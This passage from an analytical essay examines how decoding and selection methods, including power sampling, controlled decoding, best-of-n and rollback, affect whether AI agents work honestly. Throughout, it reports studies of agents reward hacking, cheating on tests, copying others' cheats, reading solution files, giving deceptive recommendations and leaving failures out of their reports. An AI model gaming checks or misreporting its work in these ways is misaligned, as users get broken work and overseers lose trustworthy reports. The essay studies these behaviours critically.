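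q(v | c) = p(v | c)^α / Σᵤ p(u | c)^α

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose applying the exponent to complete answers instead. The result is the power distribution:

π(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

The sum runs over every answer y′ that the model could write. With α above 1, both formulas favour what is already likely under the model, but Karan and Du prove that they aren't equivalent, as people often assume. The probability of a token is the total probability of all the complete answers that continue with it. Low temperature adds up those probabilities and then applies the exponent, while the power distribution applies the exponent to each answer and then adds. For two answers with a probability of 0.1 each and an exponent of 4, adding first gives 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, and adding last gives 0.1⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 0.0002. Low temperature therefore gives more weight than the power distribution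 does to tokens that lead to many different answers.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, work out exactly what separates the two. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the next-token probabilities of the power distribution:

π(v | c) = p(v | c)^α × ζ(v) / Σᵤ p(u | c)^α × ζ(u), where ζ(v) = Σ p(f | c, v)^α

Here f stands for a possible rest of the answer after v, and the sum in ζ runs over all of them. The proof takes three steps:

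1. An answer that starts with c, continues with v and ends with f has probability p(c) × p(v | c) × p(f | c, v).
2. Raising this to the power α and adding up over every f gives p(c)^α × p(v | c)^α × ζ(v).
3. Dividing by the same total for all candidate tokens cancels p(c)^α and leaves the theorem.

Without ζ, this is the formula for low temperature. ζ equals 1 if v has only one possible continuation, and it shrinks as the model spreads its probability over more of them. With n equally likely continuations, it is n^(1−α). Ji and colleagues describe ζ as reflecting the quality of the continuations, but it is computed only from the model's own probabilities, so it measures quality only where likely answers are good.

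### A shortcut with six endings

Suppose an agent must choose between a shortcut and real work. Its first step is toward the shortcut with probability 0.6 and toward real work with probability 0.4. The shortcut leads to six equally likely endings, while real work leads to only one. Each complete shortcut answer therefore has a probability of 0.1, and the complete work answer has a probability of 0.4.

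With an exponent of 4, low temperature gives the shortcut a weight of 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 and the work a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, so the model takes the shortcut 84% of the time. The power distribution also multiplies each weight by ζ, which is 6 × (1/6)⁴ = 1/216 for the shortcut and 1 for the work. The weights are then 0.0006 and 0.0256, so the model does the work 98% of the time.

This calculation favours real work only when real work is the path with the single ending. If real work has a first-step probability of 0.6 and six possible endings, and the shortcut has a first-step probability of 0.4 and one ending, the same calculation favours the shortcut.

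| Rule | Chance of real work, one way to finish it | Chance of real work, six ways to finish it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% | 60% |
| Low temperature (T = 0.25) | 16% | 84% |
| Power distribution (exponent 4) | 98% | 2% |

The second version seems at least as realistic for agents. A programmer can complete a migration in many ways, and each honest report has its own details, whereas "All tests pass" is a stock phrase that fits any task. Maths problems are closer to the first version, because correct derivations tend to reach the same answer, while errors lead to many different ones.

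Ji and colleagues use a similar example about adding 2 and 2, in which the model can plan or guess. The model starts by planning 40% of the time. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing 55% of the time. Low temperature lowers the chance of planning to 16%, while the power distribution raises it to 55%. The example works because planning is both more accurate and more predictable. Ji and colleagues also warn that their method could sharpen a model's dangerous knowledge or biases as effectively as its mathematical reasoning.

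### Steering towards honesty instead of likelihood

A decoder can aim for something other than likelihood. Suppose the goal is to multiply the probability of every complete answer by a weight w(y) and rescale. The next-token rule that achieves this is

π(v | c) ∝ p(v | c) × E[w(y) | c, v]

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and E is the average weight over all the ways the model might complete the answer after v. Setting w(y) to p(y)^(α−1) gives the power distribution. If w(y) is 1 for honest answers and 0 for all others, the average is the chance that the answer will be honest.

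Any distribution over complete answers breaks down into next-token probabilities, just as the model's own distribution does. A decoder that adjusts one token at a time could therefore produce any distribution over the answers the model can write, if it had the future term E. Next-token control is limited by the information available about where each token leads and by the computation needed to get that information.

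In the first version of the two-path example, suppose 10% of shortcut continuations and 80% of work continuations end in an honest report. The shortcut then gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the work gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the decoder picks the work 84% of the time. If it samples normally after that first choice, the share of honest reports rises from 38% to 69%. If it keeps applying the rule with perfect knowledge of the future, every report is honest. Swapping the first-step probabilities to 0.6 for work and 0.4 for the shortcut raises the chance of work to 92%. Unlike the power distribution, this rule therefore favours work in both versions.

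Honesty and hard work are still separate targets, because a model can fully satisfy this rule by taking the shortcut and disclosing it. A user who wants complete work would need a different weight, such as the share of requested parts that pass their checks.

### Learning to predict the ending

Nobody knows the true chance that a half-written answer will end honestly, so a practical method has to estimate it. FUDGE, a method by Yang and Klein, trains a small classifier to make this kind of estimate. Yang and Klein label complete texts by whether they have the desired property, then cut each text off at every possible point. Each fragment keeps the label of its complete text, so the classifier learns to predict from a partial text whether the finished one will have the property. At each decoding step, FUDGE multiplies the probability of each of the model's 200 most likely tokens by the classifier's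 prediction for that token, then rescales the results. By Bayes' rule, this would give the right distribution if the predictions were perfect and every token were included.

In one test of FUDGE, the model was given the second-to-last line of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to complete the couplet with a line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, never succeeded on its own. Fine-tuning raised its success rate to 21%, and FUDGE raised it to 44%. In one couplet, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". "Clear" would have made sense after seven syllables, but FUDGE chose "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. However, the average grammar score for the couplets fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

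Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extend the idea from yes-or-no properties to any numerical reward. Their scorer estimates V(c, v), the average reward of the finished answer if the unmodified model continues after v. The decoder then samples from

π(v | c) ∝ p(v | c) × exp(λ × V(c, v))

where λ sets the strength. They prove that this rule gives the best balance, at each step, between expected reward and departure from the model's usual next-token probabilities. It is not the best balance for whole answers, which would require the average of exp(λ × reward) instead of the exponential of the average reward.

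The two versions can behave quite differently at high strength. In the two-path example, with a reward of 1 for an honest report and 0 otherwise, the Controlled Decoding rule picks the work path 73% of the time at λ = 2, and the whole-answer rule picks it 71% of the time. At λ = 10, Controlled Decoding picks it 99.9% of the time, while the whole-answer rule picks it 84% of the time because it still gives some probability to the honest answers that begin with the shortcut.

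Mudgal and colleagues tested their method on a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS. When the reward was the length of the reply, adjusting individual tokens gave a better trade-off than two standard training methods. When the reward was how helpful and harmless the reply was, adjusting individual tokens barely improved on those methods. Generating several continuations of up to 32 tokens, keeping the one with the highest score and repeating worked much better, but not as well as choosing among finished answers.

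The likely reason is that helpfulness, unlike length, is hard to predict. When Mudgal and colleagues tested the scorers on pairs of finished replies, the scorers picked the reply people preferred in only 63% of pairs, against 71% for the reward model they had learned from and 50% for guessing. Predicting whether a model will complete a task honestly is probably more like predicting helpfulness than predicting length. Optimising for helpfulness also made the replies longer, and using a penalty to keep length constant lost part of the improvement.

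A scorer's errors can also build up over a long answer. If it overrates one path by 5%, relative to the alternatives, at each of 100 steps, that path becomes 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, times as likely as it should be. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that seemingly harmless errors in a learned scorer can cause catastrophic failures in this way. Its remedy, VGB, sometimes backtracks by deleting recent tokens, with probabilities that depend on the scorer and the model. VGB is provably more robust to the scorer's errors than standard decoding, but it generates more tokens.

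To train a scorer of this kind on an agent's own runs, someone could check each final report against the log, label every earlier point in the run with the result, and train a classifier to predict that label. Unlike RAD, which matches only the latest eight tokens, the classifier could read the log. But the classifier needs examples of both outcomes. If the model admits a failure once in a million runs, an ordinary collection of runs will contain no admissions. The labels also have to be right, because a decoder guided by a faulty check will steer towards whatever passes it.

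### What looking ahead costs

Computing the future term exactly is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences for the next ten tokens. Each practical method for the power distribution therefore samples a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

Karan and Du use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which starts with a draft and repeatedly revises it at random. With their settings, it works as follows:

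1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the answer so far, and rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep the new version or go back to the old one, with odds that favour the version with the higher probability under the power distribution and correct for how easily the model proposes each.
4. Do this ten times, then add the next block.

For an answer of L tokens, the method generates about 10 × L / (4 × 192) times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. That is 8.84 times as many for the paper's average maths answer of 679 tokens. The multiplier grows with length because later revisions can go back to the beginning of the answer. By the same formula, an answer of 10,000 tokens would take about 130 times as many, which makes the method a poor fit for long agent runs.

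Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. For each of the eight most likely next candidates, they sample eight continuations, raise each continuation's probability to the power α − 1 and average the results. On maths problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for the Markov chain method.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates 64 candidate answers in parallel and weights each one to correct for the difference between low temperature and the power distribution. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the method copies them and drops the weak ones. It took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 10 to 43 times for Karan and Du's method. This saves waiting time more than computation, because the hardware still generates up to 64 tokens for every one the user receives.

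Azizi and colleagues also prove that sampling at temperature 1/α makes the weights as stable as possible among all rules that don't use future tokens. Low temperature is therefore the best starting point for reaching the power distribution, though it can be badly wrong without the correction.

None of these figures include the extra work of looking ahead with an agent. The rest of an agent's run depends on what its tools return, so sampling possible futures means running the commands. If one candidate deletes a database or sends an email, discarding that candidate doesn't undo the action. Looking ahead would require a separate copy of the files and services for each candidate.

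### Gains on benchmarks

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) compare these methods under one set-up, using their own versions of Power-SMC and of the method from Ji and colleagues. Their paper, *Reasoning with Sampling*, has the same main title as Karan and Du's earlier one. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen2.5-7B solved with a single answer. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

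| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2026 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 35.9 | 2.0 | 33.0 | 29.4 |
| Low temperature | 62.3 | 5.7 | 64.3 | 29.5 |
| Karan and Du's method | 67.4 | 8.2 | 66.8 | 29.4 |
| Ji and colleagues' method | 70.4 | 9.4 | 66.2 | 27.5 |
| Power-SMC | 69.8 | 7.4 | 64.9 | 28.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 71.9 | 9.4 | 68.9 | 30.2 |

Low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement on MATH500 and HumanEval. Looking ahead adds 5 to 10 points on MATH500 and at most 5 on HumanEval. It barely improves results on the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

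Zhou and colleagues changed only where the Markov chain method starts rewriting an answer. A long answer often depends on one early decision, such as which proof technique to use, and a random starting point rarely falls before it. If the decision comes at token 20 of a 2,000-token answer, only about 1% of rewrites reconsider it. Zhou and colleagues therefore start mostly at points where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. In their test, rewriting from those points changed the final answer more often than rewriting from points without a jump. An agent's decision to take a shortcut may also come early, and a method that mostly revises later text would leave it in place.

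The Qwen2.5-7B tested here is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and it has had no reinforcement learning on solving problems. When Ji and colleagues applied their method to a DeepSeek maths model that had already had reinforcement learning, it solved about five more problems out of 500 on MATH500, four more out of 164 on HumanEval and six more out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. Reinforcement learning seems to have already provided most of the gain that sharpening offers. Today's frontier models have had far more reinforcement learning, so they probably have even less to gain from sharpening.

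Sharpening can also reduce a reasoning model's effort. Azizi and colleagues found that applying a strong exponent from the first token tended to make Qwen3-4B end its reasoning too early. At temperature 0.25, its HumanEval score fell from 46.8% to 40.8%. Their method avoided this loss by raising the exponent gradually over the first 100 tokens, and scored 50.6%.

### Do the gains come from the power distribution?

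Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none of these samplers reaches the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. The Markov chain method soon accepts almost no text that is less likely than what it already has. In Ji and colleagues' method, the probabilities of long continuations differ so much that the most likely one determines the average. In Power-SMC, the effective number of candidates fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and changing the exponent had little effect on the output.

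They conclude that the samplers work by keeping high-probability text, which a simpler procedure can also do. Their procedure generates 16 candidates at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH500 it scored 70.0% with the base Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for Power-SMC, and the two methods tied on the instruction-tuned version. These results support their explanation for maths, but the evidence is weaker elsewhere because the simple procedure did worse than Power-SMC on GPQA Diamond for all three models they tested. Zhou and colleagues found that their method usually beat picking the most likely of several finished answers for a similar number of tokens, so a better sampler may still help.

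To test the power distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to imitate it. The instruction-tuned Qwen model improved from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, the best results of any method they tried on it. On MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini improved less from this training than from Power-SMC. The base Qwen model began giving answers that were far too short, and Talwar and colleagues reported no score for it.

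That collapse is a problem for anyone who wants a model to do more work. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. If the average is 0.9 per token, an answer with 50 extra tokens is about 190 times less likely, and with an exponent of 4 it is about 1.4 billion times less likely. Ordinary sampling can still produce long answers because there are far more of them, but the exponent removes most of that advantage. Talwar and colleagues point out that the usual samplers avoid the collapse because they don't reach their target distribution. A closer approximation could therefore make the model do less work.

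Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found a different problem when they combined power sampling with voting. They generated eight answers per problem and compared a plain vote with one that weighted each answer as the power distribution would at an exponent of 4. The weighting lowered scores in seven of nine comparisons. The largest drop, from 34.1% to 15.7%, was on competition maths with a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

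Correct reasoning can be spread over several moderately likely answers, which together win a plain vote. The exponent boosts whichever single answer is likeliest, which may be wrong. In one setting, the weighting raised the average share of probability on correct answers from 43% to 46%, but the strongest wrong answer gained even more. The same exponent also affects some problems much more than others, because its effect depends on how much the answers to each problem differ in probability.

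These results are better evidence about likelihood as a guide than about power sampling in full, because with only eight long answers, such steep weights usually give nearly all the votes to one of them. In another test, Yang and colleagues found that weighting agreed with repeated sampling on 99.55% of questions, but the candidates they weighted had already been selected by Power-SMC and were not ordinary samples. The Nemotron result is still striking, because favouring the model's likeliest answer scored lower than the 21.5% it achieved with a single ordinary answer taken at random.

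None of these studies measures whether sharpening changes the hack rate or the share of requested parts that an agent completes. Anyone with an open model could get an early indication without building a sampler. They could collect honest and cheating runs on the same tasks and add up the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, leaving out the tool output. If a cheating run's total is higher by 2, it is about 7 times as likely as the honest one under ordinary sampling and about 3,000 times as likely with an exponent of 4. If cheating runs tend to have higher totals, power sampling would probably make the agent cheat more.

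## Drawing several answers and choosing one

Power sampling is meant to account for the whole answer while the model is still writing it. A simpler approach is to let the model finish several answers and then choose among them. This works even with the newest closed models, because it doesn't need logits and their answers still vary between runs. Drawing n answers takes about n times as much compute as drawing one.

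### What each method needs

| Method | What the user gets | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The first answer that passes a check | A check that rejects bad answers more often than good ones |
| Majority vote | The most common answer | Comparable answers, and a model that gives the right one more often than any single wrong one |
| Best-of-n | The answer with the highest score | A score that ranks good answers above bad ones, including unusual bad ones |
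| Rollback | One answer with the rejected passages rewritten | A check that works on unfinished text |

Resampling without a check doesn't help, because a second draw is no better on average than the first. Voting needs no check, but it makes the model's most common behaviour more frequent. If a model is honest in 80% of independent draws, a majority vote of five will be honest 94% of the time, but that falls to 16% if the model is honest in only 30% of draws. Voting also works better for maths answers than for agents' reports, which rarely match word for word, so someone would first have to reduce each report to comparable items, such as "done" or "not done" for each part.

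Best-of-n can also choose among single steps. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose four or eight actions at every turn. A second model picked the one most likely to make progress, which the agent then carried out. On tasks in a computer terminal, pass rates rose by 5–10%. The agents also got better at following instructions, testing and debugging, and they repeated fewer failed commands, which is roughly what users want when they complain that a model shirks.

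However, the selector, the model that picked the actions, was always better at these tasks than the agent. The two agents solved about 47% and 73% of the tasks alone, while Kimi-K3, one of the selectors, solved about 88%. Even ten extra points would leave both agents below Kimi-K3's score, so a user who has Kimi-K3 might get better results by having it do the whole task. These results don't show what happens when the best available model selects its own actions.

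Rollback discards only the bad passage. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, withhold the latest 40 tokens from the user while a guard model checks the text so far every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the text, the decoder deletes the 40 tokens and the model rewrites them, up to five times.

The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and requests that can elicit harmful content. Without any intervention, about 12.3% of responses were harmful. Contrastive decoding on every token lowered this to 6.6%, but at that strength the answers almost never beat GPT-4o's in a quality comparison. When the decoder used the same method only to rewrite flagged passages, 4.6% of responses were harmful and the answers won about half of the comparisons. When the model instead wrote a short self-criticism before continuing, 4.5% of responses were harmful and the answers won 56% of the comparisons.

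Nobody has shown that using a guard to trigger rollback improves honesty or effort. The guard would have to compare the report with the log, which is harder than recognising instructions for a bomb. If it could do that, rollback would help when a report leaves out an admission, because the model can still add one in the last 40 tokens. It would not help when the agent skipped work it should have done thousands of tokens earlier.

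### Deliberation and honest recommendations

The best-known evidence that redrawing an answer favours honesty comes from *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that tested models on dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis. The model has to choose between accepting the praise and crediting the teammate, which would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Yuan and colleagues wrote some of the dilemmas and adapted others from an existing collection by adding downsides to honesty.

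They tested Gemini 3 Flash and six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families. For the open models, they read the probabilities of the two options either straight after the dilemma or after the model had deliberated. They told the model to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or didn't specify a length.

When models answered straight away, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as its disadvantages grew. They were more likely to be honest when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but changing its reasoning level made a negligible difference. These results give little reason to expect that a higher effort setting will make a strong model more honest.

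Some of the improvement came from asking the model to deliberate rather than from the deliberation itself. Often the model's preference had already shifted to the honest option before it wrote any reasoning. A decoder that only lengthened the reasoning would not reproduce this part of the improvement, which comes from changing the input.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the effect either. They removed the final decision from Gemma 27B's reasoning and used Gemini 3 Flash to predict it. Gemini identified about 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which they describe as no better than chance. But because the sample was half honest and half deceptive, these rates mean that a prediction of "deceptive" was right about 95% of the time (53 out of every 56). The reasoning therefore contained a good deal of information about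 the decision, and Gemini seems to have defaulted to "honest" when the evidence was unclear.

### Why deceptive answers flip more often

Yuan and colleagues also drew five deliberations for each dilemma at temperature 1. They grouped the dilemmas by the first recommendation and counted how often the other four differed from it. The others differed much more often when the first was deceptive than when it was honest. The researchers interpret this as evidence that deception is "metastable", meaning that a small disturbance can dislodge it.

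Base rates alone would produce this result. Suppose every draw has an 80% chance of being honest, regardless of the dilemma and the previous draw. A new draw would then flip 80% of deceptive answers and 20% of honest ones, even though the previous answer has no effect on the new one.

The same is true when some dilemmas tempt the model more than others. Let h be the probability of an honest draw on a particular dilemma. The probability of drawing a deceptive answer and then an honest one is (1 − h) × h, and the probability of the opposite order is h × (1 − h). These are equal, so over all the dilemmas the two kinds of flip are equally common. To get the flip rates, we divide that common number by the share of first draws of each kind:

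flip rate of deceptive answers / flip rate of honest answers = share honest / share deceptive

If 80% of a model's draws are honest, its deceptive answers will flip on a redraw four times as often as its honest ones, however much its rate of honesty varies between dilemmas. For example, if the model is always honest on 60% of the dilemmas and honest half the time on the rest, deceptive answers flip 50% of the time and honest ones 12.5%. Any model that is usually honest will show this asymmetry, so it can't be evidence that deception is less stable.

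The flip rate of deceptive answers is still useful on its own. In the last example, a user who spots a deceptive answer and draws again has a 50% chance of getting an honest one, while redrawing every answer leaves the share of honest answers at 80%.

Two of the other tests have a similar problem. Deceptive answers also flipped more often when Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemma, but base rates could explain this if the reworded versions are no more likely to elicit honesty than the originals. The same happened when the researchers added random noise to the model's internal state at every step of the deliberation. To rule out the base-rate explanation, the noise would have to raise the overall share of honest answers. The noise mostly had no effect when the model answered immediately.

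Tests of what happens within and between deliberations are more informative. In one, Yuan and colleagues forced the model to answer after each sentence and measured how long it kept to one option. It kept to honest answers for longer than deceptive ones. They used equal numbers of deliberations that moved towards honesty and towards deception, which removes at least part of the difference that would appear simply because a model is honest most of the time.

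In the other test, they took the internal states at the end of two deliberations that had reached the same decision and moved gradually from one state to the other. If each decision occupies a single connected region, the model should produce the same decision at every point along the way. The table shows how often it did when no noise was added.

| Model | Between two honest answers | Between two deceptive answers |
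|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% |

This comparison doesn't depend on how often the model is honest, so it is the best evidence that deceptive answers are more fragile. But the difference is clear in only two of the four models. The other two showed it only after the researchers added noise, and for Qwen it was small.

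Even a solid result here would be about recommending deception, which is different from deceiving. An agent could reliably advise people to admit their mistakes and still leave its own out of a report. In this test, the model has no failed work of its own to hide, and its answer has no consequences. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't capture what a model would do under stress. The model also picks between two options that people have labelled honest and deceptive, and some of the labels are debatable. In one dilemma, the option labelled deceptive is for a pregnant woman to conceal her pregnancy from a community that might shun her.

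### How many draws it takes to get one honest answer

Choosing among answers can't help if none of them is good. If each independent draw is honest with probability p, the chance of at least one honest answer in n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draw has a 10% chance of being honest, 16 draws contain at least one honest answer 81% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that figure falls to 1.6%, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 draws. That is not feasible when each draw is an agent run that lasts hours. Changing the instructions would cost less and could make an honest answer much more likely on each draw.

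An average honesty rate over many tasks can make resampling look more useful than it is. If a model has a 10% chance of being honest on each draw for every task, sixteen draws will produce at least one honest answer on about 81% of tasks. But if the model is always honest on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, sixteen draws will still produce an honest answer on only 10% of tasks. Running each of a few dozen tasks several times would show how the honest answers are distributed.

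Choosing among whole runs also can't yield more work than the best run contains. If an agent completes six of ten parts in a typical run and eight in its best, choosing gains at most two parts over a typical run. Merging runs that complete different parts could gain more, but Greenblatt's merging model failed to flag that one of its inputs was a blatant cheat.

### How well the check tells good from bad

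Drawing several answers helps little without a way to pick out a good one. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. The vote did worse because the models made the same mistakes. When several got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

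*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. If γ is the correlation between voters, the spread of the vote among n of them is the same as among

n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

independent voters. This never exceeds 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. On questions where most voters are wrong for a shared reason, adding more of them only makes the wrong result more certain. Repeated draws from one model have the same weights and training, so users should expect them to share errors too.

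A user who has a check can keep drawing answers until one passes. Suppose 30% of answers are honest, and the check passes 90% of the honest ones and 20% of the dishonest ones. Of every 100 answers drawn, 27 are honest and pass, and 14 are dishonest and pass, so the user gets an honest answer 66% of the time (27 out of 41). If the check passes both kinds equally often, the figure stays at 30%. Drawing more answers changes neither result, because each answer that passes has the same chance of being honest.

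The calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds:

odds of honest work after the check = odds before × (pass rate of honest answers / pass rate of dishonest answers)

Here the check multiplies the odds that an answer is honest by 4.5. If only 5% of answers are honest to begin with, 19% of those that pass the check will be honest. A second check with the same pass rates would raise the original 66% to 90%, but only if its errors are independent of the first one's. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that asking more language models to judge an answer can make them more likely to accept a wrong one when they miss the same errors. A check on the log and a judge that reads the report are more likely to fail in different ways than two judges that read the report.

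A check that passes bad answers is usually worse than one that rejects good ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that a user can make up for wrongly rejected answers by drawing more, but extra draws don't help the user tell a false pass from a true one. Wrong rejections still do harm. If the check in the example passed only 45% of honest answers and still passed 20% of dishonest ones, the share of honest work among the answers that pass would fall from 66% to 49%.

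A check also needs retesting whenever the model changes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed check more often. If an upgrade raised the pass rate of dishonest answers from 20% to 50%, with everything else the same, the share of honest work would fall to 44%. More answers would pass, which would look like an improvement to the user.

### Selecting harder against a flawed score

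Best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring answer, rather than accepting any answer above a pass mark. As n grows, it finds rarer answers, including any that score well for the wrong reasons. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever overestimated the item's value most.

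They describe each answer by its percentile u, the share of the model's answers that score below it. If q(u) is the true quality of answers at that percentile, the expected quality of the answer that best-of-n returns is

∫₀¹ q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

The term n × u^(n−1) puts more weight near u = 1 as n rises. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n rises, the expected quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses once. If it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold.

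Suppose half of an agent's runs are poor and score lowest, 48% are honest and good, and 2% cheat so well that they score highest. Best-of-n returns an honest run if the n draws include at least one honest run and no cheating runs. The probability of this is 0.98ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ.

| Runs drawn | Returns honest, good work | Returns a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 2% |
| 5 | 87% | 10% |
| 16 | 72% | 28% |
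| 64 | 27% | 73% |

Drawing five answers works best here. Drawing 64 takes 64 times as much compute as drawing one, and the chosen answer is usually a cheat, even though the model cheats in only one run out of 50.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) show the same decline in practice. They drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama 3.2 3B and chose one using a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. They also tried penalizing unusual answers. For the penalty, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those, so its error measures how unusual an answer is. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best number of draws and then at 512. BBH-Hard is a varied set of reasoning problems.

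| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K, the source of its training data. On the other two tests, choosing the most typical answer worked better without the reward model than with it. Preferring typical answers makes sense for an agent that rarely cheats, but if an agent cheats in most runs, an honest report would be unusual and the penalty would make it less likely to be chosen.

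Another remedy is to select less aggressively. Khalaf and colleagues recommend soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With a λ of 0, the score has no effect, and a very high λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Their HedgeTune procedure finds the best λ or n from a sample of answers whose score and true quality the user knows. For agents, someone would have to check each run in the sample against its log. In the example above, a sample of 50 runs has a 36% chance of containing no cheats, and nothing in such a sample would lead the procedure to stop at five draws.

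Zhao and colleagues found a clear case where selection replaced honest work with a cheat. Their memorised "compiler" came from a search program that has a coding agent write many versions and builds on those that pass the most visible tests. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search chose the table of memorised answers because it passed 97% of the visible tests, even though it passed none of the held-out ones.

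Better tests don't always narrow the gap between visible and held-out results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap either, and the worst cases often got worse.

A selector can also judge candidates without a score. Bhandari and colleagues used one that read the proposed actions before the agent carried any out and judged which would make real progress. An action that would only improve a test score therefore had no automatic advantage, although the selector could still choose one that merely looked like progress.

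### Retrying with earlier attempts in view

Drawing answers until one passes can produce cheating even when every draw is independent. If an agent cheats on 5% of attempts at a task it can't complete honestly, it has a 56% chance of passing by cheating within 16 attempts. Such a loop therefore needs a limit on attempts.

An agent that can see its earlier attempts can become more likely to cheat from one attempt to the next. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents resubmit raised cheating on ImpossibleBench by 5 percentage points, but raised the average pass rate on the original, solvable SWE-bench tasks by only 3, from 80% to 83%.

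In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three models also played ten games of Wordle in a row, with full memory of earlier games. They often played several games before first reading the solution file, but after that they almost always read it again. This doesn't prove that the first cheat made them more willing to cheat, because an agent that has found the file no longer has to search for it, and the runs with one cheat may be the ones most prone to cheating. Two other models never cheated in this set-up.

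Experiments that insert a cheat into the agent's record give better evidence about what causes cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When the record showed a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% did. When the record presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it. These figures come mainly from one OpenAI model, and the effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

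Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. Cheating then rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. No agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Agents copied cheats even after those cheats had been rejected. Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated anyway. Later agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. That is a good reason to start each new draw in a fresh conversation and delete rejected attempts, although deleting them also removes useful feedback about honest mistakes.

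Faulty feedback can lead an agent away from correct work even when the agent has no intent to cheat. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each programming problem and showed models one failing test per turn. All six models solved fewer problems after revising their code than on the first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse over eight rounds of feedback, although it improved steadily when the tests were right. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, but for most models the most common failure was gradually shifting to solve a different problem that fitted the wrong tests. Code that recognised the test inputs was relatively rare. A model that trusts a faulty test is making a mistake and not necessarily taking a dishonest shortcut, but the user gets broken code in both cases.

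Corrections can also spread through the record. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning.

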